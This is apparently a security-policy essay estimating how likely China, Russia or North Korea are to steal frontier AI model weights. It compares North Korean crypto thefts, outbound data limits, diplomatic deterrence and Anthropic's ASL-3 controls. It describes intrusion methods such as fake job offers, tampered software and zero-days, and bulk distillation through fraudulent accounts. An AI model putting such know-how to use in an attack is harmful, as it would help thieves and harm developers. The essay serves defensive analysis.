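A strict limit on how much data can leave a data centre makes stealing the weights much harder. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they broke in. The last two rows of the table use limits that RAND suggests for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. At 400 kilobytes an hour, theft would take too long to be practical. The monthly allowance is weaker. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts could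 take the smallest useful copy in about ten weeks, though it would be unusual for 50 researchers to use their full allowance every month. RAND's general guideline is to let out less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, a full copy would take at least a century, and the 125-gigabyte version a little over six years.

These are proposals, and only the limit a developer enforces protects its model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* cites the AI developer Anthropic and RAND on such limits. They are difficult for any company that sells access to its models, because a great deal of data has to leave every day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the size of the weights and the predictability of a model's normal traffic as advantages for the defender, and the huge number of requests that customers expect to make as an advantage for the thief.

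Suppose a developer sends its customers 50 gigabytes of text a day and limits uploads to that amount. A thief who hid stolen data in a tenth of that traffic would need 400 days to take the full two terabytes, which is close to the time the BRICKSTORM intruders had. But text generally compresses much better than weights do. If the developer could compress its text to a tenth of the size, it could cut the limit to 5 gigabytes a day without cutting off any customers, and the same thief would need about 11 years. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by having the most capable models only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply. Thieves can also compress the weights they steal. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies how much this helps them, and still counts upload limits among the most straightforward and effective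 defences.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about limits on output. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely harm those users. Limits also protect only the routes they cover. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* deliberately excludes the case of a thief who uploads the weights through a developer's laptop, which is where a North Korean intrusion usually starts. If a company measures every byte leaving its public service but lets engineers copy weights to their own computers, a thief can still steal the weights from those computers.

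The specialisation objection is therefore strongest at the removal stage. Suppose North Korea has a 30% chance of reaching an exchange's signing service and a 90% chance of getting the coins out from there, for an overall chance of 27%. Suppose also that China has a 60% chance of reaching a developer's weights. If nothing limits outgoing data and China gets the file out 80% of the time, its overall chance is 48%, well above North Korea's 27%, and the minimum holds. If a strict limit cuts the chance of removal to 10%, China's overall chance falls to 6% and the minimum fails, even though China is twice as likely as North Korea to reach its target. North Korea's record can help a developer estimate how likely intruders are to reach the weights, but not whether they would get the weights out.

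Using the model is less of an obstacle for a large state. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and the 4-bit copy would fit on seven. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips, but an intelligence agency with a few users of its own doesn't need that many.

### Does North Korea only steal money?

North Korea's hackers also steal information, often using the same methods to break in. CrowdStrike says LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA concentrates on defence and manufacturing companies. The group repeatedly targeted European aerospace firms with fake job offers in 2024 and 2025, and used zero-days against defence manufacturers. Its other targets include American manufacturers, some in specialised fields such as hydroelectric power.

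The closest of these cases to model theft is a series of attacks that the security firm ESET described in 2025. ESET is confident that Lazarus attacked three defence companies in Central and Southeastern Europe, some of which were involved in developing drones. The hackers sent their targets a job description and a tampered PDF reader to open it with, then installed a program that gave them full control of the computer. ESET suspects that they mainly wanted proprietary information and manufacturing know-how. A frontier model is also proprietary technology that took a lot of money and expertise to make.

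A newer campaign combined the fake job offer with a rarer tool, a Windows zero-day. According to Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026), Lazarus attacked defence organisations in Europe, India and Brazil with tampered PDF software, then used the zero-day to gain the highest level of control over infected machines and blind their security software. SecurityWeek's *Fresh Windows Zero-Day Exploited in North Korean Cyberattacks* dates the campaign's start to early 2026 and says that it mainly targeted aerospace and aviation. Google attributed no zero-days to North Korea in 2025, so that year may have been a lull, or the hackers may have avoided being caught.

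The zero-day helped the hackers stay unnoticed once they were inside the company. It didn't get them in, because an employee had already done that by opening the software. This matters for the stage comparison because a thief who has to copy a very large file also needs to stay unnoticed.

The spies and the thieves also share tools. Since 2022 LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA has used zero-days in Windows, Chrome and hardware drivers to install FudModule, malware that hides by tampering with the core of the operating system. GOLDEN CHOLLIMA has reportedly used FudModule too. CrowdStrike finds that all three groups use fake recruitment, tampered software and supply-chain compromises, the method behind the 3CX attack of 2023. It traces all three to the same older families of malware, and thinks TraderTraitor's operations split off from the main group in about February 2019. The people who rob exchanges therefore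 seem to have come out of a group that also did espionage and sabotage. This is good evidence that the early stages of an intrusion take general skills rather than ones specific to theft.

The objection does have some support. CrowdStrike thinks North Korea moved its cryptocurrency malware experts and its intelligence collectors into separate units, and that they very likely still work apart. North Korea would have little reason to separate them if the two jobs were the same. There is also better evidence that North Korean spies got into these defence companies than of what they took. Andariel's theft of blueprints from South Korean infrastructure networks shows that they can steal technical files, but blueprints are far smaller than a frontier model.

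### Is spying better practice than robbery?

China and Russia have specialists too, and their speciality looks closer to model theft than North Korea's does. A hacker who collects source code or email for an intelligence agency has to work out what is valuable in an unfamiliar network, copy it without changing anything, and leave as few traces as possible, but doesn't have to launder what they take. In the table of stages, this experience is most useful for removing the asset, which is the stage where experience of stealing cryptocurrency is least useful.

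The advantage of experience in espionage is easy to exaggerate, though. Even at 100 kilobytes each, the 60,000 State Department emails that Chinese hackers took in 2023 would come to only 6 gigabytes, or 0.3% of a two-terabyte model. Stealing emails gives hackers practice at avoiding detection, but not at getting terabytes past a limit on outgoing data. Hackers who steal money can also be patient. COIN360 reports that North Korean hackers spent six months posing as a trading firm before they took $285 million from Drift Protocol in April 2026.

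A good counter-reply is that other governments can't simply order their hackers to be as good as North Korea's at deceiving engineers. A fake recruiter has to sound plausible to a programmer, sometimes on live video, and keep up a false identity for weeks. Binance said that the September approach was more convincing than any deception it had seen. By then TraderTraitor had been operating separately for about seven and a half years, if CrowdStrike's date is right. A Chinese or Russian unit that started today could read the many published accounts of North Korea's methods, but it would still have to learn by trying, and its early attempts would probably be clumsy.

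Russia has already started using North Korea's method. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, reports that a branch of the Russian hacking group Sandworm has been posing as recruiters and IT firms since at least May 2026. It approaches IT professionals and system administrators around the world and gets them to install a tampered version of WireGuard, a program for making private network connections. System administrators are useful targets because they tend to have access to everything. This shows that another state can take up the method, but not that it can use it as well as North Korea does.

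North Korea's head start matters less when the later stages of a theft are harder. A state that is half as likely to get in can match North Korea if it is twice as likely to complete the rest of the theft. Against a developer whose engineers can read the weights and send out data freely, no state could do that if North Korea would already complete the rest 80% of the time. North Korea could then be as dangerous as China, unless China got in by another route, such as a zero-day or a recruited employee. Against a developer that strictly limits both kinds of access, North Korea might complete the rest only 10% of the time, and a state with more patience and better tools could plausibly double that.

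## Would fear of exposure or diplomatic cost hold China or Russia back?

China and Russia have more reason than North Korea to avoid getting caught. This probably makes them less likely to attempt a theft, because exposure might harm trade or diplomatic talks, and less likely to succeed, because hackers who must stay hidden have fewer methods to choose from. But the history of Chinese and Russian hacking suggests that neither effect is very large when the aim is to copy secrets.

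### How little North Korea minds the blame

In November 2014 hackers wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and published its employees' private emails and several unreleased films. Prothom Alo reports that Lazarus was accused of doing this as revenge for *The Interview*, a comedy that mocked Kim Jong-un. The hackers openly announced the attack with a threatening message on employees' screens. The FBI blamed North Korea within a month, and in January 2015 President Obama imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations, including the Reconnaissance General Bureau, and ten individuals.

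The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 was even more conspicuous. WannaCry spread from one computer to the next without anyone clicking on anything, and it infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's public hospital trusts. The attack drew worldwide attention but brought in well under $1 million in ransom payments. The American and British governments both blamed North Korea that December.

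In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the Sony hack, the WannaCry attack and the Bangladesh Bank theft. The US Treasury sanctioned Lazarus and two related groups in 2019, and prosecutors charged two more men in 2021. None of the three men has stood trial. Meanwhile, North Korea's annual cryptocurrency thefts grew roughly fourteenfold between 2018 and 2026.

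Public blame hasn't been enough to stop North Korea's hacking. The penalties may have limited it, because nobody knows what North Korea would have stolen without them. But they may also have made hacking more attractive, since a government that can't earn much money legally has more need of stolen money.

North Korea tolerates blame after a theft, but its hackers still try to avoid being interrupted during one. At Binance they erased evidence of their malware and stayed hidden for nine days before moving any coins. They could not hide the transfers themselves, because anyone can see them on a public blockchain, and this helped other companies freeze about $2.85 billion.

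### Does a cautious state have a harder job?

A state that fears exposure has to steal the weights and also keep the theft secret, which is harder than stealing them. Suppose that China would succeed in 60% of its campaigns against an AI developer, and that half of those thefts would later be discovered. Chinese officials who regard an exposed theft as a failure would then see a 30% chance of success, but the developer would still lose its weights in 60% of the campaigns.

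Exposing a theft later doesn't undo it, so the thieves' caution protects the developer only if it changes what they do beforehand. For example, they might decide against copying data quickly because that would set off alarms, or against approaching dozens of employees because one of them might report it.

China or Russia might also give up sooner. North Korea went back to Binance after the security team caught it in June, but a state that feared exposure might have stopped. In the earlier illustration, 58 independent attempts together gave a 63% chance of at least one success. If every failed attempt carried a 10% risk of public exposure, and the state gave up for good once exposed, that chance would fall to about 15%. A state three times as likely to succeed on each attempt would reach only about 35% under the same conditions.

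This is a serious objection to the minimum estimate, because much of North Korea's success seems to come from persistence. Its strength depends on how often a failed attempt publicly exposes the state behind it. If the risk is 1% per failure instead of 10%, the first state's chance is about 51%, not far below 63%. The lower risk may be more realistic, because a company that blocks an attack often doesn't know who was behind it, and has little reason to announce it if it does.

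China and Russia also work hard to keep the risk of exposure low. SWP lists command, control and deniability as three aims of China's cyber policy. China's top military body directly supervises the most escalatory operations, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. China leaves much of its routine espionage to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, whose involvement makes it harder to hold the government responsible.

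Russia gets a similar benefit from criminals. Dutch intelligence services found that one Russian military hacking group's activity was hard to tell apart from other Russian hackers' because the group used criminal resources. SWP thinks such methods make it harder for governments to agree on a response, especially in the EU, where sanctions depend closely on attribution. But it doesn't think they will stop investigators from tracing attacks to their sponsors.

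Exposure does make hacking harder. Since American indictments named members of Russia's hacking units, researchers have watched those units so closely that the units risk early discovery, which can force them to redesign an operation or slow down. But exposure can also teach hackers to hide better. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security firm FireEye, describes a Chinese group that had relied on the same tools since 2009. When a report exposed one of the tools in late 2014, the group replaced many of them, and some of the replacements were harder to detect.

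Hackers working for a cautious government can still take risks. SWP warns that China's contractors judge risk differently, so the ministry may accept more risk than it meant to. An example is the Sichuan Silence researcher who tried to cover his tracks with ransomware.

The need for secrecy should therefore make China and Russia somewhat less likely to succeed, mostly by making them less persistent. Their hackers have more practice than North Korea's cryptocurrency thieves at staying hidden for long periods, which partly offsets this.

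### What happened after China promised to stop?

The best test of whether fear of exposure or diplomatic consequences would restrain China began on 25 September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping declared that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The declaration covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. It left the two governments free to spy on each other for political and military purposes, which Fortune's *China's Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016) called "fair game".

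Nine months later, American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise, and FireEye reported that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by 90% in two years, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). Intelligence officials quietly agreed that activity had declined, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

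FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 successful network intrusions since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives the number of intrusions active in three of the months: more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. An intrusion that lasted half a year is counted in several months' figures.

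Activity had already fallen by more than 40% by July 2015, two months before Obama and Xi spoke, which makes it harder to credit the promise for the decline. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014 and treats the agreement as one point in a longer change.

The last figures may also be too low. Intruders can go unnoticed for a year or more, and FireEye published its report in June 2016, only weeks after the final month it counted, so it could hardly have found every intrusion under way in May. It could also see only the networks it had access to. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* makes the broader point that nobody can be certain of the true level of hacking.

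There are several explanations for the decline, and they have different implications for AI developers.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Would a similar threat protect an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| China feared sanctions | The US was reported to be preparing them in August and September 2015, and activity dipped before Xi's visit | Yes, if China believed the threat |
| China reacted to indictments | The US charged five army officers in May 2014, just before the decline began | Perhaps |
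| Xi reorganised the army and fought corruption | The reforms brought scattered hacking units under central control | No |
| Spies took over from soldiers and hid better | Unnamed officials told the Washington Post that much of the work had moved to the Ministry of State Security | No, and thefts would be harder to notice |

The army explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, notes that a Chinese military intelligence unit once gathered information for state-owned companies. In 2012 one of China's national oil companies asked military intelligence for material on American oil and gas firms. After 2015 the unit probably turned away from such work because the army wanted it for military purposes. Xi's anti-corruption campaign was also meant to rein in people like army hackers who stole secrets for a company on the side. Lawfare, an American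 site on law and national security, adds that treating China's government as a single actor can be a mistake.

The evidence for a move to the Ministry of State Security is mixed. The American think tank CFR reports the officials' claim, but it also reports that the head of US counterintelligence had "no indication" from companies that anything had changed. Security firms reported new attacks on pharmaceutical companies three weeks after the promise.

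FireEye also found 13 groups that broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Three of the groups got into four firms involved in making semiconductors, though FireEye saw no data theft there. Another group broke into an American software company in 2012, then returned in 2014 and packaged files on navigation projects, apparently to steal them. It came back in early 2016 and looked at files from the same project, but took nothing. The group may have been holding back, or it may have found nothing new worth taking.

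By April 2018 there was still only limited evidence of Chinese intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement, according to the think tank CNAS (2018). But CNAS thought the agreement's wording was ambiguous enough to make violations hard to prove, and it expected more capable hackers to keep going after China's priority targets. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies that manage other firms' computer systems. They said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security in a campaign that began in about 2014. If the charges are right, some of China's commercial spying continued throughout the decline and reached its victims through their suppliers.

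Nobody seems to have published a count that continues FireEye's, so the visible decline is certain for only about two years, though it may have lasted four. It had ended by the 2020s, when Chinese hackers were stealing source code from technology companies. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* had warned that Beijing could resume the spying at any time "with greater stealth".

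Diplomatic pressure probably contributed to the decline. The clearest sign is the further dip before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought China might have arranged to avoid bad publicity. But a pause before a summit would do little to protect an AI developer over five years. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and planned to meet again in December, so such pauses could add up to a good part of a year, but hackers already inside a network could wait them out.

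### What would China risk today?

China has done more provocative things than steal trade secrets. In February 2024 American agencies said that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They believed that it was preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis. China denied it. The American response included a court-approved operation to remove the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers, which inconvenienced the hackers but was not a serious penalty for China.

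China's intrusions into American telecoms companies also drew a limited response. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company that it said was directly involved. The Trump administration later planned sanctions on the Ministry of State Security, but halted them to protect a trade truce, according to NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. The administration also shelved several security measures, including a ban on China Telecom's American operations, before a planned meeting with Xi, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*.

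Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) describes China as both the biggest cyber adversary of the United States and the country with the most economic leverage over it. Trade gives China a reason to behave, as the political objection assumes, but it also gives the United States a reason not to punish China, a protection that North Korea lacks.

Deterrence depends on how much China would lose because it was caught, which may be a small part of what it has at stake overall. Suppose Chinese officials value a frontier model at $10 billion and think a campaign has a 40% chance of success and a 50% chance of being publicly blamed on China. The expected gain is $4 billion. Ignoring the cost of the campaign, the penalty for being blamed would have to exceed $8 billion to deter them, however large China's total trade with the United States may be.

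Of the possible penalties, China has most reason to fear losing access to chips. On 16 November 2026 Washington announced further limits on the advanced chips that companies such as Nvidia can sell to China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". A theft would give China one finished model, whereas chips help Chinese companies train and run every later one. If Beijing expected to lose access to many chips over a theft, it would be sensible to hold back.

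The political objection is therefore stronger now than the telecoms case suggests, but other evidence from the same months weakens it. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that on 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai and said the practice dated from at least late 2024. China called the accusation unfounded. Less than three weeks later Xi was in Washington, where the two governments agreed on tariff cuts and talks about AI.

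Anthropic said in February that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that the companies faced a "near-zero expected cost" and calls for escalating sanctions. It also concedes that China could retaliate by restricting critical minerals, another example of how the economic relationship limits American punishment.

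Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July for distillation that amounted to theft, and American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

This is imperfect evidence about weight theft. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, companies carried it out, and the US government said only that Beijing probably knew about it. A break-in by Chinese intelligence would be more serious and harder to excuse. Still, the summit went ahead despite accusations that Chinese firms had distilled American models.

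The Nvidia affair may turn out to be a closer test. Exame's *China acusa EUA de usar caso de CEO da Nvidia* (2026) reports that American intelligence officials linked a Chinese businesswoman to the Ministry of State Security and said she had sought information about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and about advanced chips. Beijing called the accusations slanderous and said Washington was inventing spy stories as a pretext for blocking technology. Huang resigned. Trump and Xi still met on warm terms on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the allegation is true, China took a considerable risk to learn about a strategic technology, and the two presidents remained on good terms after the operation was exposed.

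### Do the new AI talks raise the cost?

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was due to meet by November. The dialogue was part of an eight-point consensus that also included a $30 billion arrangement to reduce tariffs, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

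The dialogue gives China a little more to lose. Its main practical element is a channel for warning the other side about dangerous AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts said they didn't expect it to cover technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. A country would likely use the channel if, for example, an AI agent broke into the other country's computer systems. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent also expects the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release.

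None of these accounts mentions a promise not to steal models, so in that respect the dialogue commits China to less than the 2015 declaration did. After a theft, both governments would still want a way to warn each other about an AI accident, perhaps more than before, since China would be running a powerful model it hadn't built. American officials might suspend the talks in protest, but they would be giving up something they also find useful.

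A theft could do more damage to the talks if they expanded. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The discovery that one side had stolen from the other's leading AI company would seriously harm trust in the channel.

### Russia has less to lose, and perhaps less to gain

Russia's position has been closer to North Korea's since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Western governments have already imposed sweeping sanctions on Russia, so the threat of a few more would deter it less than it would deter China. Before the invasion, the United States responded to the SolarWinds intrusion and Russian election interference together by imposing sanctions and expelling ten diplomats, measures that have since become routine.

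Russia has also taken risks that a government very worried about exposure would be unlikely to take. Western officials say its military intelligence service recruited people to put explosive packages on cargo planes bound for North America. SWP notes that Russia uses such recruits partly to limit the diplomatic fallout if they get caught. So Russia does care about the fallout, but it seems to respond more by hiding its role than by giving up the operation.

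Russia may now have more reason for caution. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin talked for more than an hour about nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine. According to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026), the meeting might prove a turning point in world history or "a quickly forgotten photo op". A Russian government hoping for sanctions relief would have something to lose if its hackers stole from an American AI company during the negotiations.

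Diplomatic consequences seem less likely to deter Russia than China from trying to steal a model. The stronger reason to doubt that Russia would try is that its motive is less certain than China's. It lacks the chips to make money from a model, so it may not want one badly enough.

### Why spying usually costs less than robbery or sabotage

Governments tend to punish spying less severely than destructive attacks or theft of money, partly because most of them also spy and don't want to establish a rule that would bind their own agencies. In 2015 hackers whom American officials linked to China took the personnel records of more than 20 million people from a US government office. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said the United States wouldn't have hesitated to do the same given the chance.

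Copying a secret also does less visible harm than stealing money or wiping computers. The victim still has the original, and the damage depends on what the thief later does with the copy. A robbed exchange can say how much money it lost, and a wiped computer has plainly stopped working. Courts can also try to recover stolen money, but they have nothing to recover when a file is copied.

Even destructive cyberattacks don't always bring a severe response. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but made files impossible to recover. It did billions of dollars of damage around the world, and the main American response was sanctions and, three years later, indictments. Quietly copying a file is unlikely to bring a much harsher response, unless the file is exceptionally important.

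China and Russia might consider a frontier model worth the risk of exposure and diplomatic damage. Both governments increasingly treat leading models as strategic technology. China has proposed limits on exporting "world-leading" language models and a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) quotes an analyst who says Beijing sees its models' hacking abilities as "strategic assets". Anthropic has also withheld from general release a model that is among its most capable at hacking.

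China could therefore regard a frontier model as a legitimate target for intelligence services, like the design of a fighter aircraft. The 2015 promise not to steal for commercial advantage might not cover it, because a model also has military uses. FireEye had the same difficulty classifying spying on navigation technology, which both armies and companies could use. Nobody could tell whether the spying was military or commercial without knowing where the data ended up.

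But a model's strategic value could also make the United States respond more harshly than it usually does to espionage. The theft would hurt a private company that had spent billions of dollars and undermine the American policy of using chip controls to stay ahead. Washington has already described industrial-scale distillation as possible theft of intellectual property, so it is unlikely to treat copying the weights themselves as ordinary spying. The most likely response is probably a mix of indictments, sanctions on the people or companies involved, and tighter chip controls. Only the chip controls would be likely to hurt Beijing much, and Washington is tightening them anyway.

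### How often would a better thief have to try?

Suppose caution does make China try less often. The danger it poses depends on the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance of success, so fewer attempts can be offset by better ones. Let *k* be the number of times more likely China is to succeed against an AI developer than North Korea is against an exchange. The two dangers are equal when:

*a*(China) × *k* × *s*(North Korea) = *a*(North Korea) × *s*(North Korea)

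Dividing both sides by *k* × *s*(North Korea) gives *a*(China) = *a*(North Korea) ÷ *k*. A state whose attempts succeed *k* times as often as North Korea's is equally dangerous if it tries 1/*k* as often. With *k* = 3, China would be as dangerous as North Korea if it tried a third as often.

The need for secrecy reduces *k*. In an invented example, North Korea has a 60% chance of trying to rob a certain exchange and a 20% chance of succeeding if it tries, so the exchange's overall risk of being robbed is 12%.

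| China's need for secrecy | Its chance of success | Effective *k* | Chance of an attempt that gives the same 12% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on success | 60% | 3 | 20% |
| Cuts success by half | 30% | 1.5 | 40% |
| Cuts success by two-thirds | 20% | 1 | 60% |
| Cuts success by three-quarters | 15% | 0.75 | 80% |

If secrecy halves China's success rate, China has to try two-thirds as often as North Korea to succeed as many times, rather than one-third as often. If secrecy cuts the rate by three-quarters, China has to try more often than North Korea.

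The size of *k* is also limited, because no chance of success can exceed 100%. China can be three times as successful as North Korea only if North Korea succeeds no more than a third of the time. If North Korea would succeed in half of its campaigns, *k* can't exceed 2, and China would have to try at least half as often as North Korea to be as dangerous.

The rule slightly understates the danger from a state that makes few attempts but carries them out well. Three independent campaigns with a 20% chance of success each and one campaign with a 60% chance both produce 0.6 thefts on average. But the chance of at least one theft is 49% for the three weaker campaigns and 60% for the single stronger one. The difference matters for model weights because a state gains nothing by stealing the same file twice.

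North Korea is almost certain to attack the largest exchanges in any given year. If a Chinese campaign is three times as likely to succeed (*k* = 3), China would need about a 33% chance of mounting a serious campaign against a given developer that year to match North Korea's overall chance of success. That seems plausible for the few companies with the best models, given that Chinese hackers are reported to have taken source code from both Google and F5. If the need for secrecy halves China's chance of success, the required figure rises to about 67%, and the public record of past intrusions isn't enough to show that China is that determined to steal from any one company.

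## Are frontier AI developers harder to breach than the firms North Korea has beaten?

A frontier AI developer's network is probably not much harder to breach than Binance's, though copying the model weights once inside may well be harder than transferring cryptocurrency. The public evidence for both judgments is thin, consisting mostly of what developers say about themselves and the few incidents they have disclosed.

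### Which attackers does Anthropic expect to stop?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, doesn't claim that it could withstand an attack by a state using its best tools. The company's current protections are called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It first applied them to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Under its policy at the time, Anthropic promised to check whether its security was "highly protected against non-state attackers".

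*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the longer list of attackers that ASL-3 was meant to stop. The list includes activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It includes state programmes only if they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques (i.e., not novel attack chains)".

Anthropic set a similar limit in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, explains that sophisticated insiders and states able to chain together new zero-days remain out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of defending against these attackers. Its admission about itself deserves a lot of weight because it knows its own defences, but its opinion of its competitors deserves less, since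 it can't inspect their networks and it looks better if everyone shares the weakness.

It is unclear which side of this line the Binance campaign would fall on. TraderTraitor works for a state and picked its victims individually, so its approach was hardly "non-targeted". But the published account mentions no true zero-day, and a similar operation could have been run by a skilled criminal gang, which Anthropic does mean to stop. If ASL-3 works as intended, it should have a reasonable chance of stopping the methods that beat Binance, but less chance if hackers combined them with a zero-day, as Lazarus did against defence companies in 2026.

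Insiders are a bigger gap. Until May 2025, the only state-compromised insiders that Anthropic explicitly excluded from the threats ASL-3 was meant to protect against were "highly sophisticated" ones. It then excluded all state-compromised insiders, along with sophisticated insiders acting on their own behalf. Anthropic explains why in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). ASL-3 was mainly a response to the risk that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, than through theft. It also thought too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much.

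That reasoning may be sound for weapons made by amateurs, but it is not very reassuring about a foreign intelligence service, which needs to recruit only one of those few employees.

Anthropic thinks more dangerous models need better security. It recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 on RAND's scale once models can replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. But it doesn't promise to reach SL4 itself. It plans to give the first kind of model protection at least as strong as ASL-3, and to respond to the second with ambitious research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. The company argues that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

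Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026. Anthropic hopes to stay "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing weights but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". "Most attackers" is a weak standard for judging protection against states, since most attackers are not intelligence services.

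The LessWrong essay argues that Anthropic probably doesn't meet even the ASL-3 standard. Part of the dispute is over which attackers the standard covers, for example employees of partner companies who can physically reach the machines that hold the weights. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because it depends on security arrangements that Anthropic has good reason to keep private.

Anthropic's aims also don't show what OpenAI or Google DeepMind could withstand. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the research organisation METR found measures to protect model weights in 11 companies' policies, but companies that promise to protect their weights can have very different attackers in mind.

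### Where would developers fall on RAND's scale?

In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, though some seemed to be at a much lower level. She helps lead a task force of about 40 people that wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 within three years, so she has talked to people who know about the developers' security. Her estimate is now about a year and a half old, a long time in an industry that has been spending heavily on security.

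Anthropic's description of ASL-3 is consistent with her estimate. RAND's SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders who already have significant access. ASL-3 also covers syndicates, but it covers only what Anthropic calls basic insider risk. If ASL-3 works as Anthropic intends, it comes close to SL3 but falls well short of SL4.

Neither estimate rests on a published audit. Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its own procedures, which it could do and still be easy to breach. Anthropic must also get external review of any risk report that covers a model able to automate AI research if the public version omits important information. Such a review could reveal more about security, depending on what the reviewers chose to publish.

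Binance's defences probably fell short of SL3, so developers that really are around SL3 would be at or slightly above Binance's level.

### Would Anthropic's controls have stopped the Binance thieves?

Anthropic lists ten measures that protect its weights. The table compares most of them with the steps of the Binance theft. The last column is a judgment about how such measures usually work, since Anthropic doesn't publish the details.

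| What the thieves did at Binance | Measures on Anthropic's list | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Got an engineer to run a fake coding test | Computers run only approved programs | Could block it, unless the malicious code runs inside an approved program such as Python |
| Took over more engineers' computers | Network segmentation; central monitoring for unusual activity | Slows the thieves and gives the security team a chance to notice |
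| Used stolen credentials and a deployment permission | Hardware security keys; approved devices only; hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts | Makes stolen passwords and old tokens less useful, but helps less if the thieves work from an engineer's own computer |
| Reached the signing service | Two people must approve access to the weights | Strong, unless the thieves control both people's computers |
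| Sent the coins out | Limits on outgoing data; restrictions on where cloud storage can be | Strong if the limits are strict |

The rule that two people must approve access is the most promising of these for a developer, because nobody needs to open the weights file every few seconds, whereas an exchange has to let software sign withdrawals all day. But the rule gives less protection if one break-in makes the next easier. If thieves have a 40% chance of taking over any one approver's computer, and the two takeovers are independent, they have a 16% chance of controlling both. At Binance, though, the first computer the thieves took over helped them take over two others. If controlling one approver's computer raises the chance of taking over the second to 80%, the chance of controlling both rises to 32%.

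In October 2024, Anthropic also said it planned to put fake model weights on its network and watch for anyone who touched them. This measure suits files particularly well, because an intruder looking for very large files in an unfamiliar network may find it hard to tell the decoys from the real weights. Touching one decoy could reveal the break-in months before any data leaves.

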